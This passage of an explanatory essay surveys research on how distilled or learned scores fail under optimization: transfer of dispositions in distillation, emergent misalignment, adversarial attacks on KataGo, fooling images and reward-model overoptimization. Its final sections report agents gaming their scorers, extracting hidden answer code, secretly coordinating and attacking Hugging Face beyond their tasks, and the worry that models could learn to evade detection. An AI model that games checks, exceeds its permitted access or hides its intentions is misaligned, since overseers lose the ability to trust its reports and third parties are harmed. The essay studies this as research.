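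Tang and Yen tried several ways to remove the effect. The two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the students by 29% for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the gap. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses made the harm-accepting teacher's students more careful, but they remained less careful than the unaltered teacher's students after the same training.

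The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite's choices hardly changed with that teacher. The students' refusals of harmful requests also did not consistently follow their teachers' dispositions, so the students had acquired a particular tendency rather than a general attitude to safety.

These results are evidence that both good and bad dispositions can copy well. That is partly encouraging for Christiano's loop, because the copy of a corrigible overseer might become corrigible even in situations that the training examples never covered. But a hidden fault in the overseer could also pass to the copy through data that looks harmless.

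Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested two ways of distilling a misaligned model. They made copies of Llama-3.1-8B misaligned by training them on harmful medical or sports responses, then used them as teachers on benign prompts. On average, the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for the original model. The rate was 58% for students trained on the teachers' filtered answers, and 67% for students that wrote their own text and received only the teacher's scores. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate was only about 25% for both kinds of student.

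Aligned teachers brought misaligned students almost all the way back to the original model's behaviour, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to the models' extensive safety training before the experiment. If so, the result shows that an aligned teacher can restore good behaviour a student once had, which is easier than instilling it for the first time.

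### A narrow fault that spreads

Another 2025 discovery, emergent misalignment, concerns fine-tuning rather than distillation. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. As Askin and colleagues recount, the model's output could also endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, none of which appeared in its training data. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice.

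The finding suggests that a fault confined to one subject in the training data can affect the model's behavior on other subjects, because the model seems to learn something more general about how to behave. If a teacher gave subtly harmful answers in one area, a student trained on them might give harmful answers in other areas too, and the resulting errors would all point in a similar direction.

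The spread is broad but uneven, and Askin and colleagues found that it depends more on the task than on the subject. A model that had learned to give harmful tutoring in medicine also did so in finance, but it was less harmful when it critiqued or summarized. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules to see whether any would let a model learn one narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, but they found no strong example.

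Corrections also generalize from one area to others. In most of Askin and colleagues' experiments, training on good answers in a single area reduced misaligned answers almost to zero, even when the original fault was in a different area. This supports the view that developers can correct a student's faults without finding each one, provided they notice that something is wrong. The training data that caused the faults in these experiments was consistently harmful, whereas the random errors of an imperfect copy give a model no such pattern to generalize from.

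### Blind spots in Go programs

Go programs come closest to a long-running version of Christiano's loop. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, by training a network to propose the moves that a tree search had chosen. Its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and it became far stronger than any human player.

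In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power in training as KataGo did, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass.

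They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and failing to detect that the ring was about to be captured. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search and 96% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of games against the standard version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. More search helped, but it took a great deal of computation and didn't remove the weakness.

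The adversaries play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them. They defeat KataGo by reaching positions that it misjudges and that hardly ever arose when it played against itself. People have since learned to use the ring strategy, without a computer's help, against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the retrained program. After the developer added examples of that attack too, another version won 56%, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The training made attacks harder to find and less successful, but it didn't eliminate the known weakness.

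KataGo is still playing to win, but it loses to the adversaries because it misjudges the board. The experiments are therefore not evidence that repeated distillation changes a system's aims. They also don't show that distillation caused the blind spot, because KataGo learns to estimate who is winning from the results of games, not by imitating the search.

They bear more directly on values if V is itself a learned judgement about which outcomes are good. Such a V could be accurate on every outcome that training produced and still have a blind spot like KataGo's, with no rules of the game to reveal the mistake. KataGo's opponents had to be built to look for its weaknesses, and they succeeded because they could query its network without limit during training. A planner that searches for outcomes with a high V has the same access to V, so it could find such blind spots even though nobody designed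 it to.

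## What happens when a learned score is optimized hard

Researchers found KataGo's blind spots by training programs to search for them. Any learned score can be tested in the same way, by optimizing it hard and then checking the results against a better judge. Researchers have done this mostly with images and language models' answers.

### Images that maximize a classifier's score

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for the images that each of two classifiers scores highest. One classifier read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. The other, AlexNet, sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and got 57% right. The search kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round, it randomly changed a copy of one of these images, and if the result scored higher for any class than that class's current best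 image, the copy replaced that image.

In fewer than 50 generations, this search produced images that looked like static but that the digit network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. When the search used images built from symmetrical and repeating patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. A person would not have guessed the intended class from most of these images.

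The images still had some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what distinguishes one class from the others. If orange on blue is enough to identify the starfish among ordinary photographs, the network can classify them without learning the rest of the animal. Its score then leaves out much of the concept, and photographs don't reveal the omission because every photographed starfish has the right shape.

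People on a website called PicBreeder had evolved the same kind of patterned image by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and many of the results look like real objects. The search could therefore have produced recognizable images, and it failed to because of the score that guided it.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network with the fooling images in a class of their own. They repeated this for 15 rounds, but the search kept finding new images with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked much better on AlexNet, where one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the "fooling" class, so it had partly learned to detect how an image was made. They also tried averaging the scores of three different networks, but the search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of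 the 1,000 classes.

A different method of training changes the result much more. Ordinary training minimizes a network's average loss on its examples. Adversarial training minimizes

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is any change below a set size, usually too small for people to notice. The network has to be right about the worst version of each training image within that distance, so this is a worst-case standard applied close to each example.

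Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized the class scores of a network trained this way. They started from a random image with roughly the colours and layout of the class, then adjusted its pixels to raise the score, keeping the total change within a limit. The randomly selected examples they published show recognizable and often realistic animals and objects. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) also describes how maximizing a robust classifier's score adds meaningful features to an image, while maximizing an ordinary classifier's score makes changes that people can't see or make sense of.

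Santurkar and colleagues' network was only 45% accurate, worse than AlexNet, but its score was safer to maximize than a more accurate classifier's. This matters for distillation because developers usually judge a student by its accuracy on ordinary examples, which in this case would have favoured the wrong network.

The Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality that relies on another network's classifications, also overrated the images. They scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, but did far worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares images statistically with real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to work on other networks too. A second learned score is therefore a poor check on the first if the two share errors.

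These experiments give a partial answer to Soares, who wanted to see whether the most facelike image would look human. They used digits, animals and objects instead of faces. As he suspected, the images that ordinary classifiers scored highest looked nothing like the real thing. With adversarially trained classifiers, the highest-scoring images did look like the real thing, at least when the search stayed near a sensible starting point. None of the experiments found the true maximum of a robust score over all possible images, so whether that image would look real remains an open question.

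It is also unclear how to apply adversarial training to values. With images, researchers know that changing each pixel by a tiny amount doesn't turn a dog into a cat, so they can generate hard examples and label them automatically. There is no similar list of changes to the world that never affect how good it is, since even a very small change in a dose can kill a patient.

### Image generators trained on a learned score

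Modern image generators already sample well before developers train them further to raise a learned score. This is closer to how a distilled reward would work in practice, because the search starts from sensible outputs.

The damage can be mild. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a test in which a generator was trained on one learned score and checked against a second, for aesthetic quality. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 queries to the first score. The paper describes this as significant overoptimization, but not severe or unreasonably fast.

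In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), a generator collapsed to producing one kind of high-scoring image. The paper takes this as a sign of deficiencies in the score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disagrees, and proves that such a collapse is unavoidable when training maximizes the expected score without restriction. If one image scores 9.1 and no other scores more than 9.0, a generator gets the highest average by producing that image every time.

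This collapse is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. Scoring individual images more accurately wouldn't prevent it, but limiting how far the generator can move from its original range of outputs would.

Work from 2026 treats overoptimization as a normal problem of the field. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each score captures only part of what people want from an image, such as beauty or how well it matches the prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes scores that rise while people judge the images to be worse. Stopping training early avoids this collapse in quality but doesn't remove its cause.

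*HPSv3++* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that stay fixed while the generator changes. As the generator improves, its images become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become unreliable. This supports the earlier prediction that a face generator would go wrong if it kept training after its discriminator had stopped, although the usual failure is a worse or more repetitive picture rather than a monstrous one.

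### Gold and proxy reward models

The most careful measurements come from language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They called it the gold model. The experiment went as follows:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
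2. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, picks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, train on 90,000 of these choices. These are the proxies.
4. The researchers optimize the language model's answers against a proxy, and use the gold model to measure how good the answers really are.

This is close to distillation. The gold model is the teacher and each proxy is a student, although the students are trained only on which answer the teacher scored higher, not on the scores themselves.

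Gao and colleagues measured optimization by how far it moves the distribution of answers from where it began. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N selection, the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. If R is the average gold score relative to where it started, the curves that fit their results are

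best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much early optimization helps and β how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-N, R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, not values from the experiment.

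| Answers compared (N) | KL | d | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who saw only that score would see steady improvement. The fall is also slow when measured in answers. Here it takes 147 answers to reach the peak but 24 million to lose the entire gain.

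Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is a good reason to trust the curve up to 60,000 answers, but a much weaker reason to trust it at 24 million.

Larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest reduction in β has a large effect. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from about 1.4 to 1.8. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

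The size of the model being optimized had surprisingly little effect on where its gold score peaked. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same distance. People who worry that more capable systems will exploit a proxy faster might have expected the larger model to peak earlier. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

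The shape of the curve also helps identify the kind of error. Independent, normally distributed noise would slow the improvement in the gold score but never reverse it. Because the score did fall, Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible. They describe how a proxy could learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

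One of their published examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model rated far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them. The pothole answer also illustrates the experiment's main limitation, that the gold model isn't human judgement either. In the terms used earlier, the experiment measures the gap between J and V, with the gold model as J. Gao and colleagues say that any gap between the labels and what people want would add to this one.

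Direct alignment algorithms have the same problem, although they train no separate reward model. They train the language model directly on people's comparisons, so V exists only implicitly in the model's probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are the gold standard. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

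### How much data and retraining help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

To derive the limit on data, suppose the true values of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of those 2M, which is on average at most √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean.

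The rule implies that K should grow with log M. If K is smaller, developers miss some of the possible improvement, and if it is larger, they risk overoptimizing. For best-of-N selection, K is about log N − 1, so the number of candidates worth comparing grows at most roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. The achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by only about 41%.

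Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The assumption that answers are independent is as severe as the one in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, since real networks generalize from one answer to another. Yet the rule still fits real networks, which is evidence against the hope that generalization will let a modest amount of data support unlimited optimization. The rule limits how much people can gain, but it doesn't imply that they end up worse off than they started.

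The natural remedy is to collect new judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict if developers retrained the proxy k times along the way, at equal distances, and α and β stayed the same each time:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under these assumptions, k rounds of distance d/k each give k times the gain of one such round, so ten rounds would reach a peak ten times as high. This can hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

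How a proxy is distilled affects how long it withstands optimization. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares two ways to distil the judgement of an expert model, which gives both written comments and numerical scores, into a smaller proxy. A proxy that learned only the scores became overoptimized within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating it with new judgements from the expert restored their agreement, but in every round it failed again just as quickly. A proxy that also learned from the comments was significantly more robust. This is some of the most direct evidence on how distilled proxies behave under optimization, and it suggests that they should learn the reasons for an expert's judgements as well as the judgements themselves.

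Other methods mostly delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though they thought this result might depend on their settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that weaker KL penalties are associated with more exploitation of the proxy, and cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces it. The chi-squared penalty from Huang and colleagues is an exception, since it provably prevents the decline in their setting.

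In these experiments, a learned V can be optimized a useful amount before outcomes start to get worse, and that amount grows with the size of the proxy and the quality of its data. Beyond that point, outcomes worsen gradually. These results fit neither the claim that any error is immediately ruinous nor the claim that a good enough copy is safe to maximize without limit.

### Agents that exploit how they are scored

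Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, which is called adversarial Goodhart. They thought their own models were too weak to do this. By 2026, AI agents that write and run software were doing something similar with the tests developers used to score them.

In June, the testing organisation METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes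 half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The tests contain few long tasks, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. But the gap between the first row and the last roughly shows how far V and U diverge. A scorer that checked only whether the answer passed would have overstated the model's horizon more than twentyfold.

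The same table also contains evidence that the model did honest work. Even when every detected attempt to cheat counts as a failure, the model's horizon is about 11 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A system that only looked for loopholes would have scored close to zero by that measure. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

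A more serious case followed in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They appear to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them.

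Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon found a shortcut to the answers but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they spent much of their later effort trying to defeat that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented one, so the agents were optimizing against their own idea of how they would be scored.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents understood the intended task well enough to worry about appearing to have done it properly. This supports the readers of Grace's essay who said that the difficulty would be getting an AI to care about what people want, not getting it to know what they want.

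Both cases are relevant because they involve search by capable systems. The agents tried many approaches at once and shared what they learned, so a weakness one agent found became available to hundreds. If a distilled V served as the scorer, its rare errors would be exposed to the same kind of search. Neither case is evidence about distillation errors as such, because the flawed scores were tests that people had designed, and nobody has traced the agents' behaviour to an inexact copy of a teacher.

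Some agents kept to the intended task. In the first hours, most of the messages were about finding valid solutions, and some agents continued to work together on these, although they had no permission to cooperate. One agent judged the activity around Hugging Face to be malicious and declined to take part. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, but this is limited evidence of restraint, because many of the others may never have found the board, and by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of the agents then using it had joined the attack.

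METR was somewhat reassured by the June evaluation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR credits OpenAI in part for not training the model on what its written reasoning reveals, since such training would reward a model for hiding its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.
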